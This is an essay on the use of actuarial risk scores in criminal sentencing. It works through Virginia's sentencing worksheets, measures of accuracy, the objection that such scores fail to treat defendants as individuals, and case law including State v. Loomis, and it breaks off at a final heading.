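# Risk Scores and the Individual in Criminal Sentencing

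## What a sentencing judge decides and what a risk score reports

At sentencing, which follows conviction, a judge decides whether to impose prison or a lesser punishment, how long it will last, and on what conditions. In several countries the judge also has an actuarial risk score, a number or category that a fixed formula produces from recorded features of the offender, such as age and past convictions. The score represents how often past people with those features reoffended. The formula, its input questions and its cut-offs together make up a risk assessment instrument.

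Critics say that a risk score leaves out the person being sentenced. Defenders reply that judges who rely on their own reading of people are inconsistent, and that a structured tool makes sentences less arbitrary. The dispute is hard to follow without some idea of the choices a judge faces and where the score comes from.

### The choice and its aims

A legislature sets the limits of the sentence for each offence, and these limits are often wide. Some American states narrow them with sentencing guidelines, which are worksheets on which an official scores the offence and the criminal record to get a recommended range. Virginia's guidelines cover about 95 percent of its sentencings for felonies, the more serious crimes. Judges there must state in court that they have reviewed the worksheets, but may then depart from the guidelines. They followed the guidelines in 81 percent of 17,866 cases in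 fiscal year 2025, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). Instead of state prison, a judge can order supervised probation, a shorter term in a local jail, repayment to the victim, drug treatment or a fine, and often combines several of these.

Judges choose a sentence with four competing aims in mind. The first is desert, which requires punishment in proportion to the offender's culpability, meaning how much blame he or she deserves for the crime. The other three concern future crime. Deterrence is meant to discourage this offender, or other people, from committing crimes. Incapacitation means keeping the offender where he or she cannot harm the public. Rehabilitation means changing the offender so that he or she stops committing crimes.

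These aims can lead to different sentences even in ordinary cases. Suppose two people committed the same theft and deserve the same blame, but one is much more likely to steal again. A judge who considered only desert would give them the same sentence. A judge who cares about incapacitation has a reason to hold the person more likely to reoffend for longer, and a judge who cares about rehabilitation might send either of them to treatment. A risk score helps with the forward-looking aims but doesn't measure blame.

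Few sentencing systems pursue only one aim. According to *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article in *Judicature*, schemes that bring risk into sentencing have generally adopted a compromise called limiting retributivism, in which what the offender deserves sets the outer limits of a sentence and aims such as preventing crime may guide the choice within them. The American Law Institute, which drafts model statutes, took a similar approach in its 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code. It asked state sentencing commissions to develop instruments that identify unusually low-risk offenders, so that courts could give them a community sanction or a shorter prison term.

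Judges learn about an offender partly from a pre-sentence report on the person's background and circumstances, usually written by a probation officer. In Britain, as Ugwudike explains in *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms* (2025), the officer is supposed to include both the risk scores and a recommended sentence, so the judge sees the scores as part of a longer description of the person. But in Virginia, only 40 percent of felony cases had a pre-sentence report, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *VCSC Newsletter Fall 2021* (2021). In the rest, the judge may have little more than the worksheets and what the lawyers say in court.

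### From parole tables to scoring sheets

The method is almost a century old. In 1928 the American sociologist Ernest Burgess searched the records of paroled prisoners for features associated with success or failure. He tested those features on a sample of past cases and used them to build a tool for estimating the risk that a prisoner would violate parole. Ugwudike sees clear similarities between Burgess's approach and the instruments that courts use now, and the basic method has changed little.

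Developers of a risk instrument start with files on a large number of people who were sentenced long enough ago for the results to be known. They then choose an outcome to count. Virginia's commission counts a new felony conviction within three years of release. Other developers count only violent crime, or include probation violations. All of these outcomes are limited to what the authorities detected, so the data leave out unsolved crimes.

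Developers then look for risk factors, which are items that precede the outcome and correlate with it but need not cause it. Some are static, such as age at the time of the offence or the number of past convictions, and nothing the offender does now can alter them. Others are dynamic, such as employment, housing, drug use and attitudes, and can improve or get worse. The distinction matters in court because a formula built only from static factors will produce the same score however much a person has changed since the offence.

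Each factor gets a weight, larger where the factor separates people who reoffended from people who did not more sharply. The simplest instruments just add the weights up:

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Here each *x* is the answer to one question, each *w* is the number of points it carries, and *S* is the total. The arithmetic can be very short. In *RM2000*, a British scale for men convicted of sexual offences, the part on violent reoffending has three questions. A man gets 3 points if he is aged 18 to 24 when he comes to be at risk of reoffending, 2 if he is 25 to 34, 1 if he is 35 to 44, and none if he is older. Past court appearances for violence add as many as 3 more, and any burglary adds 2. A total of 0 is low risk, 1 or 2 is medium, 3 or 4 is high, and 5 or more is very high. So a man of 22 with no record of violence or burglary scores 3 and counts as high risk on his age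 alone. The same man at 36 would score 1, which is medium.

Other instruments use logistic regression, a standard statistical model that turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + S)}}$$

The constant *a* comes from fitting the model to the past cases. Because *p* rises whenever *S* rises, the model ranks people in the same order as the plain sum.

Historians of the field usually divide risk assessment into four generations. The Council of State Governments Justice Center's *Risk Assessment Instruments in Correctional Settings* (2013) describes the first as unstructured professional judgment, in which an assessor formed a view from training, files and conversation with the prisoner. The second generation scored mainly static factors, the third added dynamic ones, and the fourth linked the score to a plan for supervising and treating the offender.

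Garrett and Monahan (2018), in *Judging Risk*, describe risk as a central feature of American sentencing until the mid-1970s, when jurisdictions began to turn from forecasts towards what offenders deserved. Interest in risk returned as states looked for ways to send fewer people to prison.

### What makes a score good or bad

Any forecast of reoffending has to start from the base rate, the share of a population that reoffends within a stated period. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, followed people convicted in Virginia in the early 2000s of crimes that made them eligible for the state's risk assessment. Between 17 and 19 percent, depending on the sample, had a new felony conviction within three years. That rate is the best estimate for a member of that population about whom nothing else is known. A risk score improves on it only if it divides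 the population into groups with different rates.

Calibration is the match between predicted and actual reoffending rates. If an instrument gives each person in a group a 30 percent chance of reoffending, and about 30 in every 100 of them reoffend, it is well calibrated for that group. Calibration can fail when officials use an instrument in another state or keep using it for another decade, because the base rate of reoffending may be different.

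A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless. If it gave every person in Virginia's eligible population the same 18 percent, the figure would be about right for the population but would not help a judge decide whom to send home. Researchers therefore also report a measure of ranking, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Stevenson and Doleac put the AUC of the version that Virginia used until 2013 at 0.579, so it ranked such a pair correctly about 58 times in 100. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every probability in the table would ruin the calibration without changing the AUC.

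Neither measure determines where to put the cut-off, the total at which "low risk" ends. Raising it makes more people eligible for lenient treatment, including more who will reoffend. Lowering it makes the lenient group smaller and safer, but sends more people to prison who would never have reoffended. How to weigh these mistakes against each other is a policy decision. The cut-off also discards information, because two offenders one point apart can get different labels while two who are ten points apart can get the same one.

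### Instruments now in use

It is hard to count the American states that use risk assessment at sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac listed 27 that used some form of it in August 2023, and six more in which at least one county used or permitted it. Their list is the best guide to practice in 2026, but its sourcing is uneven. For eleven of the 27 states, the source is a law review article from 2014. The list also covers different practices. Colorado's entry concerns only sex offenders, and Iowa's rests on a ruling by the state's supreme court that judges may consider the scores.

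The instruments Ugwudike lists include OASys (the Offender Assessment System) in the United Kingdom and COMPAS in the United States. COMPAS is a commercial product best known from the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*. The LSI-R and its successor, the LS/CMI, which score an offender's needs as well as criminal record, are used in Australia, Canada, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

Garrett and Monahan describe risk tools ranging from simple checklists and scorecards to algorithms. Ugwudike writes that basic logistic regression models spread from the 1990s onwards and that several tools now rely on more advanced machine learning, which can handle more factors. The added complexity does not always improve predictions much. When Stevenson and Doleac trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on a much wider set of facts about the same Virginia offenders, its AUC was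 0.591, hardly better than that of the state's points table.

### Virginia's worksheet for larceny

Virginia was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines, and it publishes the form, which was designed for a limited purpose. In 1994 the legislature abolished parole and lengthened prison stays for violent offenders, which was going to be expensive. To free prison space, it asked the new sentencing commission to find out whether an instrument could identify the 25 percent of prison-bound drug and property offenders who posed the least risk, so that judges could sentence them to something other than prison. The *2014 Virginia Code* (2014) still included the 25 percent goal, to be pursued with "due regard for public safety needs." The commission had an instrument by 1996, began testing it in pilot courts in 1997, and took it statewide in July 2002.

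The form is an extra page of the guidelines, Section D. *Risk Assessment A New Approach to Sentencing Non Violent Offenders* explains that probation officers and prosecutors fill it in when the main offence is a drug, fraud or larceny charge and the ordinary guidelines already recommend incarceration. People with a current or past violent felony are ineligible, as are those who face a mandatory minimum term. The form recommends an alternative sanction if the total falls below the cut-off; otherwise the ordinary recommendation stands. By design, the score can only help the defendant. The commission originally set the cut-off to divert a quarter of such offenders if judges followed every recommendation. In fiscal year 2025 the form recommended an alternative in 49 percent of 4,225 cases, and judges followed about half of those recommendations.

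Virginia's instrument for sex offenders also adds up points, but it can expose offenders to longer terms rather than offer them leniency. A total of 28 points or more raises the top of the recommended range by 50 percent, 34 points doubles it, and 44 points raises it by 300 percent. The bottom and the midpoint stay the same.

The commission has substantially revised the nonviolent form once. Its study from 2010 to 2012, published in the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2012 Annual Report* (2012), showed that two instruments predicted better than one, so the commission recommended separate forms for drug offenders and for larceny and fraud offenders. Its 2025 report recounts this history and mentions no later revision, although other changes to the guidelines took effect on July 1, 2025.

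A hypothetical defendant shows which facts the larceny form uses. He is 22 and has just been convicted of stealing power tools from a building site. He has one earlier felony conviction, also for theft, and his probation for it ended before the new offence. He started a warehouse job two months ago and has a small daughter. The ordinary guidelines recommend incarceration, so the officer turns to Section D, which has five factors.

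| Factor on the larceny form | The defendant |
|---|---|
| Age at the time of the offence | 22 |
| Gender | Male |
| Prior adult felony convictions | One |
| Prior adult incarcerations | None |
| Under legal restraint (such as probation) at the time of the offence | No |

The officer finds the points for each answer, adds the five numbers and compares the total with the cut-off to place the offender in one of two groups. In the commission's research, 19 percent of property offenders in the low-risk group had a new felony conviction within three years of release, compared with 38 percent in the higher-risk group. The gap was wider for drug offenders, at 12 percent compared with 44 percent.

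These are rates for groups, and most people in all four groups had no new felony conviction in that time, including 62 of every 100 higher-risk property offenders. The higher-risk label means that the defendant resembles people who were reconvicted about twice as often as those labeled lower-risk. Larceny offenders are the most likely of Virginia's nonviolent offenders to reoffend, so the form recommends alternatives for them less often than for drug or fraud offenders.

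All five factors are static, and they don't include the warehouse job or the daughter. A man with the same record but no work or family would get the same total. An instrument's designers can include facts like these. The commission's 2001 research listed never having married among the significant predictors, and some of the instruments Ugwudike describes include questions about employment and family relationships. The instrument would then weight a job by how much it had mattered, on average, across past cases. The judge would still have to learn what this job means to this defendant, and whether he is likely to keep it, from the man himself, his lawyer, or a pre-sentence report if there was one.

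## The objection, premise by premise

Suppose that the young man who stole the power tools scores above the cut-off on Virginia's larceny form. The form recommends no alternative, and a judge who had been considering probation sends him to prison. His lawyer complains that the sentence depended on a score that was really about other people. Set out in steps, the complaint is this:

1. A just sentence must fit the person who receives it.
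2. A risk score summarises how other people behaved who share a few recorded features with that person.
3. So a sentence that depends on the score does not fit the person, and it wrongs him or her.

Few people would reject the opening premise, though they disagree about what "fit" requires, and the next line just describes how the instruments work. But the conclusion doesn't follow from them. A doctor who picks a dose on the basis of trials with other patients may still pick the right dose for this one. The argument needs another premise, to connect where the score came from with the injustice of the sentence. There are at least four candidates:

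- The inference claim: the conduct of others cannot show what this person will do.
- The omission claim: the score leaves out facts that bear on the just sentence.
- The respect claim: punishing on a forecast wrongs a responsible agent, even if the forecast is accurate.
- The hearing claim: the state owes a convicted person a hearing, and an answer, from another person.

The inference claim is about evidence, but the other three rest at least partly on a view of what the state owes the people it punishes, which no study of accuracy can settle.

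### Changing the case

The four claims are distinct, because if the details of the young man's case changed, some would hold and others would not. They are easy to confuse because a lawyer could make all four on his behalf.

Suppose Virginia's form also counted his job, his daughter, his schooling and everything else in a pre-sentence report. That would largely answer the omission claim. It would not answer the respect claim, because the judge would still be sending him to prison partly for thefts he has not committed. It would not answer the inference claim either, because his new total would still come from the records of other men, even if those men were more like him.

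Part of the omission claim might also survive. A risk formula would count the daughter only as a predictor of reconviction, but the judge may also care that prison would take away her father. That bears on the sentence but not on the risk, so a better forecast would not capture it. In *Iudicium ex Machinae*, a defence of fully automated sentencing, Thomsen (2020) argues that formulas in general can handle such facts. Either a fact is irrelevant to the just sentence, or a theory of sentencing can state why it matters, in which case a programmer can give it a weight and a judge can enter whether it is present. This is a good answer to the idea that every case is too unusual for any formula. But it applies to a formula for the whole sentence, and an instrument that only forecasts reconviction has no place for the daughter's loss of her father.

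Suppose some future instrument studied this man alone and was never wrong. The inference claim would fail, but the respect claim would still stand. The philosopher Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, quotes Ronald Dworkin's view that detaining someone on an actuarial prediction, however accurate, "denies his claim to equal respect as an individual." Jorgensen also sees a difficulty in applying such ideas at sentencing. On one common version, the state must presume that citizens are law-abiding until their own conduct shows otherwise. The young man's conviction has already shown otherwise, so anyone who makes the respect claim for him has to explain what respect still requires after a guilty verdict.

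Virginia's form raises a further difficulty because its score can only help a defendant. A defender of the form can say that nobody punished the young man on a forecast, since he got the sentence the ordinary guidelines recommended and someone else got a lighter one. But a man of 45 with the same record and the same theft might have gone home, and the only difference between them would be a forecast. Supporters of the respect claim have to decide whether withholding leniency because of a forecast is as bad as adding punishment because of one.

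The result is different if the judge bases the punishment on the theft alone and uses the score only to decide who gets a scarce place in a job-training programme. The respect claim then gives little reason to object. The inference claim is as strong as before, because if other men's conduct cannot show what the defendant will do, it cannot show that he needs the place more than another defendant does.

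The hearing claim is also independent of the other three. The judge might listen to the young man for an hour, answer every point his lawyer makes, and then follow the score anyway. That would satisfy the hearing claim, at least on its face, but would not affect the others. Or if a machine weighed every relevant fact, made no forecast, and chose the sentence a wise judge would have chosen, the young man would still have gone to prison without another person hearing him out.

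### An open and unbiased tool

Much of the criticism of risk scores concerns race and secrecy. Jorgensen describes an analysis of arrests in Broward County, Florida, in which COMPAS, the commercial instrument from the *Loomis* case, disproportionately misclassified Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. Critics of the secrecy argue that defendants cannot challenge a calculation that neither they nor the judge can follow.

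Both complaints are serious, but better data and fuller disclosure could in principle address them. Jorgensen sets them aside as "mostly problems with using algorithms badly." She argues that however developers clean or supplement the data, the score still depends on a reference class, the group of past people with whom the instrument compares the defendant. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, also distinguishes faults in particular tools from a more basic unease that would remain if those faults were fixed.

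The individual objection is different from a complaint about bias. A complaint about bias compares groups, so it wouldn't apply to a tool that served everyone equally badly. The individual objection is about what a court owes to one man, and it would apply even if he were the only defendant a judge ever sentenced with a score. Virginia's larceny form is a good way to test this difference, because the state publishes it and it has only five questions. If the commission dropped the question about gender and showed that the form's errors fell equally on every racial group, the young man's lawyer could still make all four claims in the same words.

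The concern about secrecy does overlap with the hearing claim. A defendant cannot answer a calculation he cannot see, so publishing the formula removes one obstacle to a proper hearing, but he still needs somebody to consider his answer.

### Holder's speech

US Attorney General Eric Holder raised the objection in a speech to defence lawyers in Philadelphia on August 1, 2014, when legislators in Pennsylvania and elsewhere were bringing risk scores into sentencing. In *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the National Association of Criminal Defense* (Holder, 2014), he made the respect claim, that a sentence should not depend on "the possibility of a future crime that has not taken place." He came close to the omission claim when he said that a sentence must rest on the circumstances of each case, along with the law, the crime and the defendant's criminal history. Separately, he warned that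 scores that counted education, social background or neighbourhood might widen disparities that were already too common.

Holder did not make the inference claim. He accepted that group data can be useful for judging individuals. In the same speech, he said that risk assessments had for years helped parole boards choose candidates for early release, and he looked forward to programmes in which federal prisoners could lower their scores and earn shorter sentences.

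Holder's praise for parole scores is harder to reconcile with the respect claim. A board that keeps a prisoner inside because of a high score is also acting on a crime that has not happened. Holder could reply that the judge has already set the punishment and that parole only shortens it. But similar reasoning would excuse Virginia's larceny form, which can only divert people from a prison sentence that the guidelines already recommend. His conclusion was cautious. He asked the US Sentencing Commission to study the question and suggested that a blend of uniform sentencing and data-driven methods might be best.

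### Starr's article

The law professor Sonja Starr published a longer critique the same year, *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014), which is mainly about discrimination. She objects to instruments that use gender, poverty, family background or neighbourhood to help decide who goes to prison and for how long. Missouri's instrument scored defendants from −8 to 7, and higher scores were better. An unemployed high-school dropout scored three points lower than an employed graduate, while a previous prison term lowered the score by only one point. Using such a score only for leniency would not satisfy Starr, because a 20-year-old dropout without a job could never be rated better than "average" in Missouri, even with a clean record and a minor offence.

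Starr argues that the US Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let accurate statistics about groups justify this kind of treatment. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the court rejected a higher drinking age for young men, even though police arrested young men for drunk driving at more than ten times the rate for young women. According to Starr, the principle behind such cases is that people have a right to be treated as individuals.

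Starr's argument is narrower than the full objection. Starr accepts that governments must generalise, but objects to particular generalisations, such as those about sex and poverty, when so much is at stake. That criticism would not apply to an instrument based only on the present crime and the criminal record. Starr also declines to make the respect claim, accepting that preventing reoffending will play some part in many sentences.

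The article makes a moderate claim about inference, that an instrument can estimate a group's rate well and still give a judge little information about one member. Using a simulated sample of 400 people, Starr estimated women's average height to be between 64.5 and 65.3 inches, but could predict only that another woman's height would be between 59.5 and 70.3 inches. Starr rejects the extreme version of this claim, writing that nobody could argue that "group averages have nothing to do with individual behavior."

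Starr's version of the omission claim is more distinctive. A judge can ask whether an unemployed offender is looking for work, whereas a points table treats every unemployed offender alike. The instruments also omit how the sentence itself would change the risk, which is what a judge who wants to prevent crime most needs to know. If the young man goes to prison, he might lose his warehouse job and become more likely to steal again, but his total on the larceny form would not show the judge this.

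These gaps would matter less if judges made up for them. In a small experiment relevant to whether they do, Starr asked 83 criminal law students to recommend sentences for two men convicted of stealing $100,000 worth of jewellery. Robert was a married executive who had stolen from his own company over time and replaced the jewels with fakes. William was 21, unemployed and alcoholic, and had grabbed what he could from an open display case. About half the students also saw risk scores, which were low for Robert and moderate to high for William.

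| | Longer sentence for Robert | Same sentence | Longer sentence for William |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without scores (43 students) | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| With scores (40 students) | 8 | 9 | 23 |

The scores raised William's sentence relative to Robert's by about 20 months, and the average sentence was five years. Since both groups read the same facts about the two men, the scores most likely led some students to care more about future crime and less about blame. Starr calls the result tentative. Judges have experience that students lack, and a real case involves far more than a four-paragraph description.

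### Recent statements

Bracanović (2025), in *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, calls this the "individualized sentencing objection" and illustrates it with an applicant for a job as a military pilot. The air force needs to know his weight, but instead of weighing him, it predicts his weight from his height, muscle mass and metabolic rate. Most people would think this unfair. The example supports the inference claim only up to a point, however, because no instrument measures future crime the way a scale measures weight. Bracanović thinks predicting reoffending is more like estimating whether the applicant will fall ill in the next ten years, which a doctor can do only by comparing him with other people.

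Chiao calls the inference claim the "Powerful Intuition", the idea that proving something about many people who resemble you falls well short of proving it about you. Chiao also raises a point closer to the omission claim, that a human judge can notice an exceptional case while an automated system applies its rule regardless. Like Bracanović, Chiao presents the objection in order to argue against it. Both focus on the inference claim, so answering their versions of the objection may not answer the respect and hearing claims.

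*The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) is more sympathetic and broader in scope. Geddes argues that statistical predictions push aside what a court could learn about a defendant's intentions, motives and moral capacities. The reasons someone might stop offending come to matter less than the features he shares with people who did not stop. Even if the form asked about children, it would count the young man's daughter as a correlate of reconviction, when she may be his reason to stop offending. Geddes also makes a form of the respect claim, objecting that such tools infer a person's future choices from the past behaviour of statistical peers. The article supports the hearing claim too, because defendants lose their part in producing the knowledge used to decide their liberty. But Geddes does not recommend banning algorithms from court.

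There are two main replies to the objection. The first is that every judgement about a person relies on generalisation. As Chiao points out, a judge who refuses bail after noting an arrestee's drug use and lack of steady work is also drawing on beliefs about other people. The second is that unstructured judgement is arbitrary, so without a formula a sentence may depend on which judge hears the case.

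Neither reply answers the respect claim, which applies to a judge's private forecast as much as to a printed score. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt accepts that consequence and, as Starr reports, wants criminal justice decisions to be made without any predictions of dangerousness, whoever makes them.

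## What the law means by an individualised sentence

American courts have not followed Harcourt. The law allows, and often requires, judges to consider what a defendant may do next, and lawyers still call the result an individualised sentence. The phrase covers at least three legal ideas: a judge's permission to consider the whole person, a duty to consider mitigation (facts about the offence or the offender that count towards a lighter sentence), and a defendant's right not to be sentenced on data about other people. A lawyer who wants to keep a risk score out of court needs that right, but the leading Supreme Court cases are about the permission and the duty.

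### Permission to consider the whole person

The US Supreme Court permitted individualised sentencing in *Williams v. New York* (1949). A jury had convicted Samuel Williams of murder and recommended life imprisonment, but the judge sentenced him to death, partly because a probation report linked him to about thirty burglaries for which no court had convicted him. The Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that the punishment should fit "the offender and not merely the crime", so a judge needs the fullest possible information about the defendant's life, including information that the rules of evidence would keep out of a trial. Nothing in *Williams* excludes a risk score. If anything, the case favours admitting one as further information.

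Congress later wrote the same principle into federal law, and *Pepper v. United States* (2011) shows how much it covers. Jason Pepper was a 25-year-old drug addict, unemployed and estranged from his family, when a judge first sentenced him for his part in a methamphetamine conspiracy. He got 24 months, far below the guideline range of 97 to 121. The government appealed, and the case moved between courts for years. By 2009 Pepper had served the 24 months, stayed off drugs for nearly five years, done well at college, married, and become a night supervisor in line for promotion. The appeals court held that none of this could count in his favour at resentencing, because that would be unfair to defendants who never got a second hearing. A new judge sentenced him to 65 months.

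Federal statute places no limit on the information a federal judge may consider about a defendant's "background, character, and conduct", and it requires the judge to consider the defendant's "history and characteristics". Because this duty is statutory, Congress could repeal it.

A formula built only from static factors would have missed almost everything that had changed in Pepper's life, which supports the omission claim. But the Supreme Court's idea of an individualised sentence included forecasting. It valued Pepper's recovery partly as evidence that he was unlikely to reoffend, and described future criminal conduct as "a central factor" that judges must assess.

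The federal rules on personal characteristics changed again on November 1, 2025. Before then, a judge calculated the guideline range, asked whether the guidelines allowed a "departure" from it, and then weighed the factors listed by Congress. The guidelines manual included policy statements on matters such as age, mental condition and family ties, some of which discouraged departures on those grounds. The US Sentencing Commission removed the second step, along with most departures and those policy statements. Judges can still depart from the range to reward help to prosecutors, which had earned Pepper part of his reduction. The commission did not intend to change outcomes, since a judge can weigh the same personal facts under the statute. A defendant with a sick child no longer has to overcome a policy statement that family ties are "not ordinarily relevant", but the change gives him no new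 right to a lighter sentence.

### A duty to consider mitigation

The constitutional duty to individualise a sentence is firmer when the penalty is death. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down the state's mandatory death sentence for first-degree murder. Three justices wrote that the state was treating convicted people as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". Two more agreed with the result because they thought the death penalty was always unconstitutional.

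In the "faceless mass" passage, the three justices objected to North Carolina's exclusion of facts about the person, not to statistics. On the same day, the court upheld a Texas law that required jurors to decide whether the defendant would probably commit more violence (*Jurek v. Texas*). The three justices accepted that forecast because the jury could also hear mitigating evidence.

Later cases settled what the sentencer must be free to hear. Ohio had allowed judges to consider only a short list of mitigating facts, which left little room for the minor part Sandra Lockett had played as the getaway driver in a fatal robbery. In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), four justices concluded that the sentencer must be able to consider any aspect of the defendant's character or record, and any circumstance of the offence, that the defence offers in mitigation. A majority adopted that rule in *Eddings v.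 Oklahoma* (1982), where the trial judge believed the law prevented him from considering the violent upbringing of a 16-year-old who had killed a police officer. A sentencer may give such evidence little weight but may not refuse to listen to it. (A damaged childhood can also make a defendant look more dangerous, a difficulty the court met later in the *Penry* case.)

The rule holds even for a narrow class of offenders. From 1973 to 1977, Nevada law made a death sentence automatic for prisoners who committed murder while serving life without parole. In *Sumner v. Shuman* (1987), the case of a man sentenced under that law, the Supreme Court ruled that this too was unconstitutional. The lower court had listed facts that could distinguish one such prisoner from another, including provocation, pressure from other inmates and behaviour in prison since the first crime. If *Shuman* applied outside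 capital cases, it would be a powerful precedent against letting a risk score determine a sentence, because risk instruments also sort people into classes, usually much broader than Nevada's.

The constitutional requirement of individualised sentencing in death penalty cases does not generally extend to other sentences. The *Woodson* justices described individualised sentencing in other cases as "simply enlightened policy rather than a constitutional imperative". The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this limit in *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991). Michigan law required life without parole for possessing more than 650 grams of cocaine, and Ronald Harmelin argued that the judge should have had a chance to consider mitigating factors. The court declined to extend the death penalty rule to his sentence, reasoning that severe mandatory penalties may be cruel but are not "unusual", because legislatures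 have used them throughout the nation's history.

*Harmelin* weakens any constitutional case against risk scores that rests on the duty to hear mitigation. If a legislature may fix a life sentence without considering anything about the offender, it is hard to see why the same clause would forbid using a formula to take some of the offender's characteristics into account. Due process, the guarantee of fair procedure, is a more promising basis for a challenge. A state that lets its judges choose a sentence may owe defendants a fair procedure for making that choice.

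Children are a partial exception to *Harmelin*. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the Supreme Court prohibited mandatory life without parole for people who committed their crimes before turning 18. Brett Jones, who had killed his grandfather at 15, argued that a judge must also find a young offender permanently incorrigible before imposing that sentence. The court rejected this in *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021). It was enough that the judge could impose a lesser sentence, as Markham explains in *Case Summary* (2021). Sotomayor, joined by two other justices, objected in her dissent (*Brett Jones, Petitioner v. Mississippi*, 2021) that the ruling "guts" *Miller*, because the judge never has to decide, even implicitly, whether the child is one of the rare ones who cannot change. After *Jones*, a judge must be free to consider a defendant's youth but doesn't have to find that he is beyond reform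 before sentencing him to life without parole.

### *State v. Loomis*

None of these cases involved an actuarial score. The best-known ruling on one arose from a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin, on February 11, 2013. Prosecutors alleged that Eric Loomis was the driver and charged him with five offences. Loomis said he had driven the car only later that evening, when he briefly fled from the police. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin lets the judge consider them when choosing a sentence within the maximum for the convictions.

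Loomis's lawyer stressed in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2015) that tests had ruled Loomis out as a source of the DNA on the gun and found no gunpowder residue on him. The judge nevertheless believed the prosecution and sentenced Loomis on the basis that he had been in the car during the shooting.

The pre-sentence report came with a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis from one to ten on three kinds of risk: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. The scores are ranks within a comparison group. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, explains that a score of 1 puts someone in the lowest tenth of the group, and that 8 to 10 counts as high. The same answers could therefore produce a different score if the developer, Northpointe, changed the group. Loomis scored high on all three scales.

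The report included a caution that the scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence, and the judge told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community." The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools. He imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

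Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge refused, saying the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court then rejected three due process arguments without dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

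Loomis argued first that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret. The court replied that he could check its inputs. His report listed 21 questions and answers, mostly about his record, including his 12 earlier arrests, and he was free to argue that the resulting score was wrong. This answers only part of his objection, because a defendant who confirms that he has 12 arrests still can't find out how much they counted, or argue that they counted too much.

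Loomis also objected that COMPAS took gender into account. The court found that this made the scores more accurate for both men and women, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender. He had not brought a claim under the Equal Protection Clause, the basis for the Supreme Court's decision in *Craig v. Boren*.

Loomis's remaining argument was that he had a right to an individualised sentence and that a score built on group data violated it. The court conceded several points. It quoted Northpointe's own guide, which describes risk assessment as "about predicting group behavior" and not about prediction for individuals. It noted that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a poor record on supervision would score medium or high for violence without having committed a violent offence. It also agreed that a sentence might violate due process if the score were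 the determinative factor.

But the claim failed, because the court judged the sentence as a whole and not each thing that went into it. The court reasoned that a score considered alongside other factors gives the judge more complete information, which makes the sentence more individualised. The judge can also disagree with the score, as Wisconsin's corrections department expects its own staff to do in about 10 percent of cases. Loomis had claimed a right against the use of group data, and the court, following the logic of *Williams*, relied on a judge's permission to consider everything. Loomis had little precedent to support him. In *United States v. Shonubi*, a federal appeals court had demanded specific evidence about the defendant, but that case concerned how much heroin the defendant had already smuggled.

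The court restricted how judges may use the scores. Judges may use them to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the terms of that supervision. They may not use them to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

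These rules are hard to apply together. For a borderline defendant who could receive either probation or prison, deciding that supervision would be unsafe means deciding to imprison him, so any influence the score has on the first decision carries over to the second.

The court also required a written notice in every pre-sentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment. It must warn judges that:

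- the developer has treated the formula as a trade secret, and has not disclosed how it weighs the factors;
- the scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and users must keep checking and updating such tools as populations change;
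- the corrections department was meant to use COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and its developer did not design it for sentencing.

The court expected officials to revise the list as research progressed. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment, *State v. Loomis*, doubts that the notice will do much good, because it calls for scepticism from judges without specifying how much. The warning about group data has a deeper problem. The court never said whether it believed a score reveals anything about a particular individual. If a score reveals nothing, a judge has no use for it in sentencing that person, and if it reveals something, the warning is too strong.

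Two justices who agreed with the result wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack distinguished considering a score, which means weighing it with other factors, from relying on it, which means depending on it. She thought reliance would violate due process, and worried that the main opinion used the two words interchangeably. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss on the record the tool's strengths, its weaknesses and its relevance to the sentence. She admitted that the court did not understand COMPAS. At oral argument the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court "needed all the help it could get," she wrote, yet it had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

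### The score as confirmation

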